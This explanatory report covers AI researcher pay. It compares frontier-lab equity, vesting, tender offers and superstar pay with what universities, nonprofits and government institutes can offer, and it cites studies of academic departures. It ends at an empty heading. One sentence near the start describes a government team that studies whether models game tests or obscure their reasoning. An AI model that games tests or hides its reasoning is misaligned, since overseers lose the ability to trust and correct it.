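# Pay and recruiting at AI research organizations that cannot offer equity or product scale

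## Who competes for AI researchers, and what is in a pay offer?

AI researchers design, train and study machine-learning models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Few people have done this work at the largest scale, and several kinds of organization want to hire them. Companies that sell the most capable models pay partly in shares, which have made some recipients rich. Universities, charities and government bodies try to recruit the same people with salaries and other things that make the job attractive.

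### The employers

A frontier lab is a company that trains and sells AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. They hire people to make models more capable and to work on alignment and interpretability, two fields that also interest almost every other employer covered here. Alignment is the attempt to make models do what people intend, and interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

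University groups consist of professors, students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate), and are funded largely by research grants. Nonprofit labs such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, depend mostly on donors and grants. Government institutes test models and advise officials. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce.

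These employers want much the same people. In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a job, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, on a team that studies whether models can game tests or obscure their reasoning. The institute sought experience in interpretability or alignment, and said its staff included people who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI is willing to base an alignment researcher in London, so a candidate could consider both jobs without moving.

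A study-only lab trains or runs large models to learn from them, and neither releases nor sells them. Such a lab could be useful because a trained model holds knowledge about whatever it learned from, and researchers with good enough tools might extract that knowledge without the risks of releasing the model or letting it act. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) calls this idea "microscope AI" and uses Google Translate as an example. Its users get translations, but a researcher who looked inside the model might get the linguistic knowledge that produces them.

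A study-only lab at frontier scale is still largely an idea, but other organizations already do parts of its work. Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI when evhub wrote up his views, and he later led interpretability research at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* compares the team's tools to microscopes. A study-only lab would therefore compete for researchers with a company that offers shares and similar work on models it sells.

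### The parts of an offer

OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Alignment* lists a salary of $295,000 to $500,000 a year, depending on location, skills and experience. It gives no figure for any other part of the pay, including the performance-related bonuses for "eligible employees." The job is at-will, meaning that either side can end it at any time, and OpenAI reserves the right to change base pay and the rest of the package.

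The next part of an offer is equity, which is pay in the form of shares, share options or other claims on the company's future value. OpenAI promises "generous equity" and again gives no number. Unlike salary, equity has upside, meaning that it may become worth far more than when the company granted it, though it can also end up worth little.

Employers are hard to compare when the value of equity is missing. Anthropic listed a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000 for its interpretability post and raised the range to $350,000–$850,000 in a later version of the advertisement. Neither range includes equity, which Anthropic described in an older version as "a major component of the total compensation". Comparing a nonprofit's salary with a frontier lab's advertised salary may therefore leave out much of the difference in pay. Researchers who care mainly about doing good also have a reason to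 want Anthropic's shares, because the company offers to match those that staff give to charity.

Employees come to own granted equity gradually, usually over several years, through a process called vesting. Start-ups have traditionally included a "cliff", an initial period before any equity vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the first 25 percent vests after a year. An employee with an $800,000 grant would get $200,000 of it after twelve months, but nothing if she left after eleven. The schedule gives employees a reason to stay, but it also makes them bear the risk of being dismissed early.

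OpenAI has now given up its vesting cliff, the time new employees must work before they receive their first shares. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end it. Elon Musk's company xAI had made a change similar to the April one over the summer. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). The change also makes the job easier to accept, because a researcher who doubts that she will like a frontier lab can try it for a few months and leave with some shares.

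Pensions get less attention, but they are one area where a public employer can look generous. OpenAI offers a 401(k), the standard American retirement account, and matches employee contributions at a rate not given in the advertisement. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to a pension. This covers only civil-service base pay, not the technical allowance the institute adds for scarce technical skills. The institute expected to fill the 2026 post at a level with a base of £44,195 and a total salary of £85,000 to £95,000. Its pension contribution would be about £12,800, which is still good but comes to roughly 14 percent of total salary, about half the headline rate.

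Two other parts of an offer are not paid to the employee. One is the computing budget, meaning how much processing time a researcher gets on specialized chips. Ideas about large models are hard to test without it, and it can cost more than any ordinary salary. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal for a new American research center, estimates that evaluating existing models takes millions of dollars a year in computing, while training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions. OpenAI's advertisement lists no computing allowance. The AI Security Institute promises "ample compute" and pre-release access to several frontier models, but it doesn't say how much compute. A candidate would have to ask how large the allowance is, and whether it is hers or she must compete for it inside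 the organization.

The other is the terms of publication, meaning whether a researcher may publish her results, how soon, and who can stop her. OpenAI's advertisement doesn't mention these terms either. Anthropic expects its interpretability researchers to help communicate results "internally and publicly", and the AI Security Institute offers "opportunities to publish", but neither phrase gives researchers a right to publish. These terms affect a researcher's later pay, because the next employer can inspect her published work. The institute itself requires applicants to show relevant, high-quality work, and suggests publications and blog posts as evidence. A researcher whose employer keeps her best results secret has less to show, although a frontier lab's name on her CV may make up for some of that.

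### Why four of the five have no shares to grant

Nonprofits cannot offer equity because of a legal rule, the non-distribution constraint, which bars them from passing their surplus to the people who control them. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) notes that many nonprofits earn more than they spend, but they must put the surplus back into their work. Because no one is entitled to the profits, a nonprofit has no shareholders and no shares to give staff. Hwang and Lund add that nonprofit managers can receive only salaries, benefits and limited forms of performance pay. Private universities are mostly nonprofits and are subject to the same rule. State universities are public bodies and have no shares either.

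A nonprofit with a rich enough donor could, in principle, pay a researcher a very large salary, within the legal limits on excessive pay, but it cannot offer shares in place of cash. Suppose a company offers $400,000 in salary and shares worth $600,000 a year. The company needs to find only $400,000 in cash, because the shares are a claim on profits it hopes to make. To match this, a nonprofit would have to raise the full $1 million every year for each such researcher. It also has fewer ways to raise the money, because it cannot sell shares to investors.

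A nonprofit cannot issue shares itself, but it may own or control a company that does. Hwang and Lund observe that two of the world's largest AI companies chose a structure of this kind. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm under its nonprofit in 2019, and Anthropic's founders gave control of the company to a trust with a charitable purpose. Both can hire with equity. An organization with a charitable mission can therefore offer shares if its structure includes a business whose profits are worth owning.

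Governments have no owners to whom profits could flow, and they set pay by public rules that leave little room to bid for one person. The Federation of American Scientists says the total pay of new PhDs at AI companies is frequently twice the cap that applies to most US government workers. It also notes that top researchers may already own equity in private companies, which complicates hiring them. A candidate who owns part of a company has a conflict of interest if the job is to judge that company's models. She may have to sell her shares, which is not always easy when the company is private.

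A study-only lab could avoid all of these rules by registering as an ordinary company, and it could then issue shares freely. But a share is worth what people expect the company to pay out, or what a later buyer will give for it, and a lab that sells no models has no obvious source of either. Many start-ups without sales have valuable shares because investors expect sales later, but a study-only lab has promised never to make those sales. If its shares rose in value anyway, one explanation would be that investors did not believe the promise, and staff who held shares would gain if the lab broke it.

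The lab might still make money from its findings, for example by patenting a drug candidate that researchers extracted from a biological model. Its shares would then have some value even if it never released the model. It is doubtful that this could support pay on the scale of frontier labs. According to evhub, even Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act on their own.

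### What the other parts of a job are worth

An employer without shares has to offer something else, and economists measure its value with a compensating differential, the difference in pay that offsets a better or worse feature of a job. For example, a dangerous job has to pay more than a safe one to attract the same person, and a pleasant job can pay less.

Suppose a researcher has two offers. A frontier lab would pay her $390,000 a year and choose her research topics, while a nonprofit would pay $320,000 and let her choose. She would give up at most $80,000 a year for the freedom to choose, so she takes the nonprofit's offer, which is $70,000 lower. A lower offer wins if it comes with a benefit that she values at more than the gap in pay. If the frontier lab raised its offer to $410,000, the gap would be $90,000 and she would go there.

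A colleague with the same two offers who values free choice of topics at $50,000 should choose the frontier lab from the start. A nonprofit with one vacancy needs only one researcher who cares a great deal about choosing her topics. With fifty vacancies, it must also persuade people who care less. If it pays everyone on the same scale, the least willing of the fifty determines how far its pay can fall below the frontier lab's.

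Only the difference between the two jobs matters, because frontier labs also offer missions, interesting colleagues and some freedom to publish. If the frontier lab in the example let the researcher spend half her time on topics of her own, and she valued that at $40,000, the nonprofit's advantage would shrink to $40,000 and she would turn down its offer.

It is hard to measure how much pay people would give up for other features of a job. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, calls the model of these trade-offs one of the cornerstones of labor economics, but reports that attempts to measure them have had persistent trouble with credibility. One reason is that people differ in ability. The most sought-after researchers can demand both high pay and freedom, so a simple comparison across people may suggest that freedom costs nothing, or even that it raises pay.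 Following the same people from job to job reduces that problem, but Lavetti finds that it has revealed other biases.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay ranging from about $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for the most sought-after researchers at frontier labs. A researcher who values freedom at $80,000 may choose between the two offers above on that basis, but the same $80,000 would matter little against a package of several million. Whether these employers can compete therefore depends on how large the gap is for the researchers they want, and on which features other than cash can close it for which researchers.

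## How do frontier labs pay, and why can they pay so much?

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. Fortune (2026) took the figure from the Wall Street Journal, which got it from financial data OpenAI showed to investors. That makes it more reliable than most numbers about AI pay, many of which come from an unnamed person describing an offer. However, the average covers the whole company and doesn't separate researchers from lawyers or sales staff.

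Other technology companies paid far less in stock at a similar stage. According to NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, OpenAI's average stock pay per employee is about 34 times that of 18 other large tech companies around the time they went public, without adjusting for inflation. It is about 4.5 times what Google paid in 2003, after adjusting for inflation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts OpenAI's stock pay at 46.2 percent of its revenue, compared with 14.6 percent for Google and an average of roughly 6 percent for the 18 companies.

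### What the accounts show

OpenAI's stock compensation has kept growing, although more slowly than its revenue. It rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal. That is $10.4 billion at an annual rate, up from about $6 billion in 2025, but only 26 percent of the quarter's revenue. OpenAI had planned to increase stock compensation by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, so it is somewhat ahead of plan.

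OpenAI usually reports its loss without stock pay, so the $2.6 billion is not part of the $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss for the quarter given in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Existing shareholders bear the cost of stock pay, because each new share makes theirs a smaller part of the company. If a company with 1,000 shares issues 20 more to its staff, someone who owned 10 percent now owns about 9.8 percent. Shareholders accept this as long as they think the staff will add more than 2 percent to the company's value.

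Anthropic's figures are better documented because the company had to publish them before it listed its shares in November 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from the company's amended filing that compensation cost an average of $106,920 per employee per month across the whole staff in the third quarter, or nearly $1.3 million a year. The $1.7 billion total was about 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

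These costs understate what employees may end up with, because companies generally record equity at its value on the day they grant it. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each drew a salary of $654,167 in 2025, plus stock and options valued in the filing at about $13 million combined. Those awards would be worth about $330 million if the company were worth $2 trillion. The Amodeis are founders and not typical employees, but a rising share price multiplies the value of an ordinary researcher's grant in the same way.

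Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options before the listing, according to the company's filing (reported in Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91 for these options. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so an average option was worth about $80. Employees also held more than 1.1 billion other equity awards.

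*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The typical employee has much less, because people who joined early hold a large part of it. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had holdings above $10 million and about 600 had more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee has something like $10 million. The option counts come from a legal filing, but the distribution comes from a model, and another estimate that Fore cites puts the number of employees with more than $100 million at 400 or more.

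The $44 million average is also a poor guide to what a rival employer must match when it recruits someone new, because options at $2.91 went to people who joined when Anthropic was worth far less. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and at $1.5 trillion when it listed. Ignoring dilution, a $600,000 grant of shares at the May valuation would have gained about 55 percent by November, making it worth about $930,000.

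Pay is also lower outside the most sought-after jobs in California. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that companies in Israel offer in-demand AI professionals 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus options. The top of that range is about twice the average salary of generative-AI developers there in early 2025.

### Turning shares into cash

Employees of a private company cannot easily sell their shares because there is no public market for them. Many companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors for cash. Tender offers make equity more attractive to candidates, who can expect to sell some of it before the company goes public.

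Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026. Employees sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, leaving several investors with less than they had asked for, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg. The employees may have expected the price to rise, as it did, but some may have kept their shares for other reasons, such as delaying a tax bill or saving the shares for charity.

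Listing makes it easier for employees to sell their stock, but they can't sell it all at once. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The price can change a lot in the meantime. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, down 13 percent but still well above the $83 that the first buyers had paid. OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer, because the company has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

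Anthropic could afford to pay more in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But unvested shares, unlike cash already paid, give employees a reason to stay. Shares also make employees care whether the company succeeds, although one employee among 5,300 has little influence on the share price.

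Besides ending its vesting cliff, OpenAI has paid cash to keep staff. CTech, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in August 2025 the company gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, largely because Meta had started trying to hire them.

### What Meta offered in 2025

In July 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. They included large cash bonuses and payments to replace equity that recruits would forfeit by leaving their old employers. Recruits could spend much of the money soon, whereas a start-up's options might take years to vest and longer to sell.

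All of these figures come from news reports on private negotiations rather than published accounts, often through people with a reason to exaggerate. Epoch AI calls Meta's $100 million packages "alleged". One of the better-supported cases is that of Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple. Bloomberg reported that Meta gave him a package of hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and Apple declined to match it.

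The largest reported figure, $1.5 billion, is often misdescribed. It refers to Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Kabir writes that Meta recruited an unnamed researcher, evidently Tulloch, with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting, $1.5 billion was the most the offer could have been worth, with top bonuses and exceptional share gains. The figure is therefore evidence of what Meta was willing to offer in the best case, not of anyone's salary. Tulloch turned the offer down and joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that he was leaving.

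Even if the Meta reports are too high by half, the pay they describe is far above earlier levels. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014. Top pay in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. OpenAI's average stock grant in 2025 was about twice the 2023 figure, not counting salary.

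Epoch AI's pay range, from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar, combines evidence of very different quality. The postdoc figure uses data from the National Science Foundation, and the estimate for professors uses a 2024 survey of computer science departments. Epoch's estimate for ordinary researchers at frontier labs, about a million dollars a year, uses Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. The superstar figure comes from news reports. The gap between postdocs and ordinary frontier-lab researchers is therefore well supported, but the gap between those researchers and superstars is much less certain.

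### How a small edge becomes a large difference in pay

Epoch AI uses the superstar effect, an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen, to help explain a pay gap of several hundred times. Under this effect, small differences in ability become large differences in pay. Epoch AI thinks the more obvious explanation, that the best researchers are several hundred times as good, is incomplete.

Rosen's effect requires one person's work to reach a very large market. A plumber can mend only one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber can charge only slightly more. A film actor's performance can reach a large audience, and a slightly better actor may bring in many more viewers. Epoch compares pay at the 90th percentile with median pay in several jobs. The ratio is 4.2 for actors but only 1.4 for truck drivers.

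It must also be hard to replace quality with quantity. If a film studio could get the same result from three average actors as from one excellent actor, it would hire the three whenever they were cheaper, so the excellent actor could not charge more than the three combined. Sprinting is the extreme case. Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 meters by 0.12 seconds, and no number of slower runners together could have matched his time.

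AI research at a frontier lab meets both conditions. A handful of models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so an improvement to one model reaches all those users at once. Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for hiring a good one, because scarce computing power limits how many large experiments a lab can run, and someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

Epoch gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. If the lab hires a second very good researcher, she will tend to find the same two results. The lab can get the third result only by hiring the better researcher, and that result might be the one that makes the next model work. With unlimited computing power, the lab could let everyone try everything, and good judgement about experiments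 would be worth less.

In a footnote, Epoch adds the condition that outstanding researchers must be rare. If a lab already has twenty of them, the twenty-first may have few ideas that the others would have missed. Pay at the top could therefore fall as more people learn to do this work, even if the market for AI keeps growing.

Competition between labs makes the effect stronger. If the labs believe that whoever first automates a large part of human work will earn trillions of dollars a year, even a slightly better chance of being first is valuable. Raising the chance of winning $1 trillion by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million. Much of what one lab gains by hiring a star is a loss to the lab she left. Epoch notes that this competition may push pay beyond what is useful to society, and compares it to high-frequency traders spending fortunes to trade slightly faster.

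A researcher who changes labs also takes knowledge with her. If she has seen the results of her old lab's failed experiments, she knows what not to try, and her new lab would otherwise have to use a lot of computing time to find out. Her old lab therefore has a reason to pay her more to stay. This part of her pay has little to do with ability, and it may disappear quickly as her knowledge goes out of date. Some top researchers also manage large teams, so part of their pay is for managing.

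It is hard to tell how much each of these matters because nobody has a good measure of researcher quality. Epoch mentions RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR, but those tasks are small and isolated, while a real project involves millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination. Without such a measure, nobody can test whether a researcher who earns thirty times as much is 5 percent better or thirty times better. Epoch also acknowledges that labs may misjudge how much quality matters.

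Large differences in productivity could also explain the pay gaps. Research takes several skills, such as inventing algorithms, writing good code and running large numbers of chips, and their effects may multiply. Someone 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of four skills would then get about five times as much done. If Rosen's explanation matters more, an employer that can't afford stars could still hire people who are nearly as good.

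### What a 2 percent improvement is worth

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train equally good models with 2 percent less computing. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing would save $200 million, while one that spends $50 million would save $1 million. The same idea is therefore worth 200 times as much to the larger lab.

An annual computing bill of $10 billion is plausible. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But a frontier lab uses part of its computing to answer customers, and an improvement in training doesn't reduce that cost. If half of the $10 billion went to training, the saving would be $100 million. A lab short of chips would probably use the spare computing to train a better model rather than save the money.

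Suppose the next-best candidate would have found a saving of 1.5 percent. The larger lab would lose $50 million a year by hiring him instead of the better researcher, and the smaller lab would lose $250,000. The larger lab should therefore be willing to pay her up to $50 million a year more than him, even though she is only somewhat better. That difference would look absurd to people at the smaller lab, where it would use up the whole computing budget.

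How much of the $200 million she can get depends on who else wants her. If the only other bidder is the lab with the $50 million budget, it will stop at about $1 million, and the larger lab can hire her for slightly more. If a second $10 billion lab bids, the two may push the offer up towards $200 million. Something like this seems to have happened with OpenAI's researchers in July 2025. Another very rich company had decided that it needed them, though they hadn't suddenly become more able.

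Real offers stay well below these ceilings for several reasons. Nobody knows in advance who will find the 2 percent saving, so a lab has to pay many researchers who don't. Teams make most improvements, so it is hard to say who deserves the money. And the saving may not last, because rivals will find the same method or hire someone who knows it.

The example also suggests that a good researcher's value depends more on the lab's computing budget than on whether it has a product. If a donor or a government gave a study-only lab $10 billion a year for computing, a 2 percent improvement would save that lab $200 million too. It could pay her $10 million a year in cash for 0.1 percent of its budget. But no study-only lab has such a budget, and a frontier lab can raise one because investors expect customers to pay for it.

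### What the shares are worth to the person who gets them

Shares can fall, so a researcher should value $600,000 of equity less than $600,000 in cash. This might help an employer that pays only cash. Suppose a frontier lab offers her $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares for a year's work, while a nonprofit offers $350,000 in cash. Suppose also that there are no taxes and that, by the time she can sell, the shares have tripled, held their value or fallen to nothing, with the chances below.

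| Shares | Chance | Value of her shares | Total from the frontier lab | Total from the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | 20% | $1,800,000 | $2,200,000 | $350,000 |
| Hold | 40% | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $350,000 |
| Fall to nothing | 40% | $0 | $400,000 | $350,000 |

The expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their chances. For the shares, it is 20 percent of $1.8 million plus 40 percent of $600,000, or $600,000, so the lab has priced them fairly. The whole offer has an expected value of $1 million, which is $650,000 more than the nonprofit's offer.

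Most people would accept a guaranteed sum of less than $1 million in place of this risky offer. The smallest sum a person would accept is called the certainty equivalent, and it depends on how cautious she is. Economists often assume that every doubling of income is worth the same to a person, so that going from $400,000 to $800,000 pleases her as much as going from $800,000 to $1.6 million. Under that assumption, the certainty equivalent is calculated by raising each possible total to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. In millions of dollars, this is 2.2^0.2 × 1.0^0.4 × 0.4^0.4, or about 0.812, so she would trade the frontier lab's offer for a guaranteed $812,000.

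Risk therefore reduces the gap from $650,000 to about $460,000. For a more cautious person, with a relative risk aversion of two, the certainty equivalent is about $670,000 and the gap is $320,000. No amount of caution can close the gap here, because even if the shares become worthless, she gets $400,000 from the frontier lab, which is $50,000 more than the nonprofit pays. Risk would help the nonprofit more if it could pay well above $400,000 in cash. At $700,000, it would win over the more cautious researcher but not the less cautious one.

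Two things reduce even this advantage, and the first is savings. A researcher who already has $2 million in the bank can afford to lose the shares. Applying the same doubling assumption to her savings and income together raises her certainty equivalent from $812,000 to about $935,000. People who have already done well at a frontier lab therefore worry less about the risk in their next grant.

The other is optimism about the company. If she thinks the three outcomes are equally likely, the expected value of the offer rises to $1.2 million, and its certainty equivalent is about $960,000 even with no savings. People who choose to work at a frontier lab probably think better of its prospects than the average investor does. The employees who kept their shares in Anthropic's tender offer may have been similarly optimistic.

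A grant also becomes harder to leave when the share price rises. Labs often grant several years of equity at once. Suppose the $600,000 is one-quarter of a $2.4 million grant that vests over four years. If the shares triple after the first year, the unvested part rises from $1.8 million to $5.4 million. She would then earn $2.2 million a year by staying, including her $400,000 in cash, and a nonprofit that could nearly have matched her pay a year earlier could no longer compete on pay. This is why Meta had to compensate recruits for the equity they gave up. If the shares instead crashed and her grant became worthless, she would have only the cash, and a nonprofit could hire her much more easily unless the lab granted her new shares at the lower price.

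### Why a start-up without a product can still pay in shares

Shares can be valuable long before a company makes a profit, because investors pay for the profits they expect later. OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The same reasoning applies to a company that has sold nothing. Globes reports that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had no product when it built its first team in Israel, yet hired researchers and engineers from Google and others from universities. It adds that start-up options appeal to people who join early, but that any gain depends on the company's success, the terms of the options and whether the employee can sell the shares.

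Suppose investors think a new lab has a one in ten chance of being worth $100 billion in ten years, and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value in ten years is $10 billion. Investors want a reward for waiting and for the risk, so they might value it at $2 billion today. Even before it has any revenue, the lab can then give a researcher 0.05 percent of the company, worth $1 million on paper.

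If investors fully believed a lab's pledge never to deploy, and expected no income from patents or other findings, the $2 billion valuation would fall to nothing. If they thought there was a 25% chance that the lab would eventually drop the pledge, they might value the company at $500 million, and the same grant would be worth $250,000. The lab could make the pledge more credible by writing it into its charter and giving an outside body the power to enforce it, but each step would lower the value of the shares.

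## What has the pay gap done to universities?

In 2001, the best-paid AI researchers in American industry earned about twice as much as the best-paid in universities. By 2021 they earned about five times as much, and the share of academic researchers leaving for industry each year had grown. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) traced both changes through the job records of 42,000 people in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. Their study is the best evidence on pay and departures, but its data end before ChatGPT came out.

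### Pay and departures from 2001 to 2021

Earlier studies mostly used surveys or tracked researchers through their publications. But people who join companies publish less, so they disappear from publication records soon after they move. Akcigit and colleagues linked paper authors to US Census Bureau records, which cover more than 95 percent of private-sector jobs and give each person's employer and quarterly earnings. They classified someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more in AI, or in a closely related field such as computer vision, than in any other field.

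A researcher at the threshold of the top 1 percent in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. The same threshold in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the gap grew by only 75 percent.

The top 1 percent is a small group, perhaps 180 of the roughly 18,000 industry researchers in the second half of the data. Ordinary pay diverged much less. Men doing AI research in industry averaged $120,000 a year in the first decade and $158,000 in the second, while the average for men in universities fell from $99,000 to $93,000. Part of the academic decline probably reflects the field's growth, which brought more PhD students and adjunct teachers into the sample. Even so, a university had to make up for something like $65,000 a year to keep a typical AI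 researcher, and more than twenty times that to keep a star.

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. If nobody came back, about 36 percent of a group of young researchers would leave within ten years at the 2010 rate, and about half would at the 2021 rate. Roughly 70 percent of those who left were still in industry after five years.

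These rates overstate the loss of professors. The sample includes PhD students who have published a paper, many of whom would have left after graduating anyway. Akcigit and colleagues also count every employer outside higher education as "industry", so a professor who joined a hospital or a nonprofit lab would count as having left for industry.

The figures probably understate industry pay, however. They include shares when they vest and the gains from options when an employee exercises them, because these count as wages. They leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the value of shares an employee already owns. The data would include $500,000 of shares that vested for a Google researcher in 2021, but not $5 million of unexercised options held by a researcher at a start-up. They are therefore least reliable for private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic both were at the time.

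They also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and Meta's 2025 offers. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million in 2025, so an income that only one in a hundred industry researchers had in 2021 may not be far above the average at a frontier lab now, even after adjusting for inflation.

### What leavers produce

Researchers who leave a university may have been planning to publish less anyway. To reduce this problem, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with researchers who moved to another university. They matched the two groups by field, age and year, and followed them for three years before and after the move. Since everyone changed jobs, a general wish for a change cannot explain the differences between the groups.

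Three years after moving, AI researchers who had gone to industry earned 63 percent more than they would have if their pay had followed that of the university movers. Among scientists in all fields, the premium was 23 percent. The AI researchers who left also published about 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents.

Patenting rose from a low base and made up for only a small part of the decline in publishing. The chance that a leaver published anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, while the chance that she obtained a patent rose by only 6. Some who stopped publishing were presumably doing research that their employers kept to themselves, and others may have moved to work that produces neither papers nor patents.

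### Who the companies take

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that companies do not mainly hire people with weak academic prospects, whose loss would hurt universities less. They used online career profiles to follow about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 26 percent were in tenure-track jobs three years later and about 5 percent worked at one of six large technology companies. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15 percent and 11 percent. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments than among others.

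The six companies are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. The study classes OpenAI and Anthropic as ordinary industry employers, so it provides little evidence about the labs that now pay the most.

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people with more AI papers were more likely to join one of the six companies. This could mean that the companies look for published researchers, or that people who want a job at Google choose to write AI papers. To separate these explanations, the economists used acceptance decisions at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers.

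Referees at ICLR score each paper from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning a marginal acceptance. Editors accepted more than 80 percent of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the outcome depended a good deal on which editor handled them. NeurIPS, another leading conference, once had papers reviewed twice, and the second editor rejected 60 percent of those that the first had accepted. Students whose papers got middling scores were therefore much alike before the decision, so if the accepted ones join Google more often than the rejected ones, the acceptance itself is a likely cause.

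Accepted and rejected authors differed overall, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones. For example, students were more common among accepted authors, so rejected students counted for more. The weighting also accounted for referee scores, age, education, and earlier jobs and publications.

An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points over the following two years. Without the weighting, the increase was 2.4 percentage points, still about one and a half times the rate among rejected authors. Even with the weighting, accepted papers scored slightly higher on average, by 0.38 points, so some of the effect may come from better work rather than from the acceptance.

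The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, and only about 2 points for other academics. The companies seem to compete hardest for people who have not yet become professors. Among students and postdocs, an accepted paper made women about 7 points more likely to hold a tenure-track job one to two years later, but had no lasting effect on their moves to the six companies. Men with an accepted paper were more likely to move to the companies, with no lasting effect on their chances of holding a tenure-track job. There were only 728 women in this group, so the estimates for them are rough.

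Employers other than the six giants also gained from the conference. Sponsors pay between $5,000 and $100,000 for a booth and a chance to meet authors. Among students and postdocs, an accepted paper raised the chance of joining one of the smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point, but only if that employer had sponsored the conference that same year. The effect is small, but a university or nonprofit could afford the same booth.

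### The missing papers

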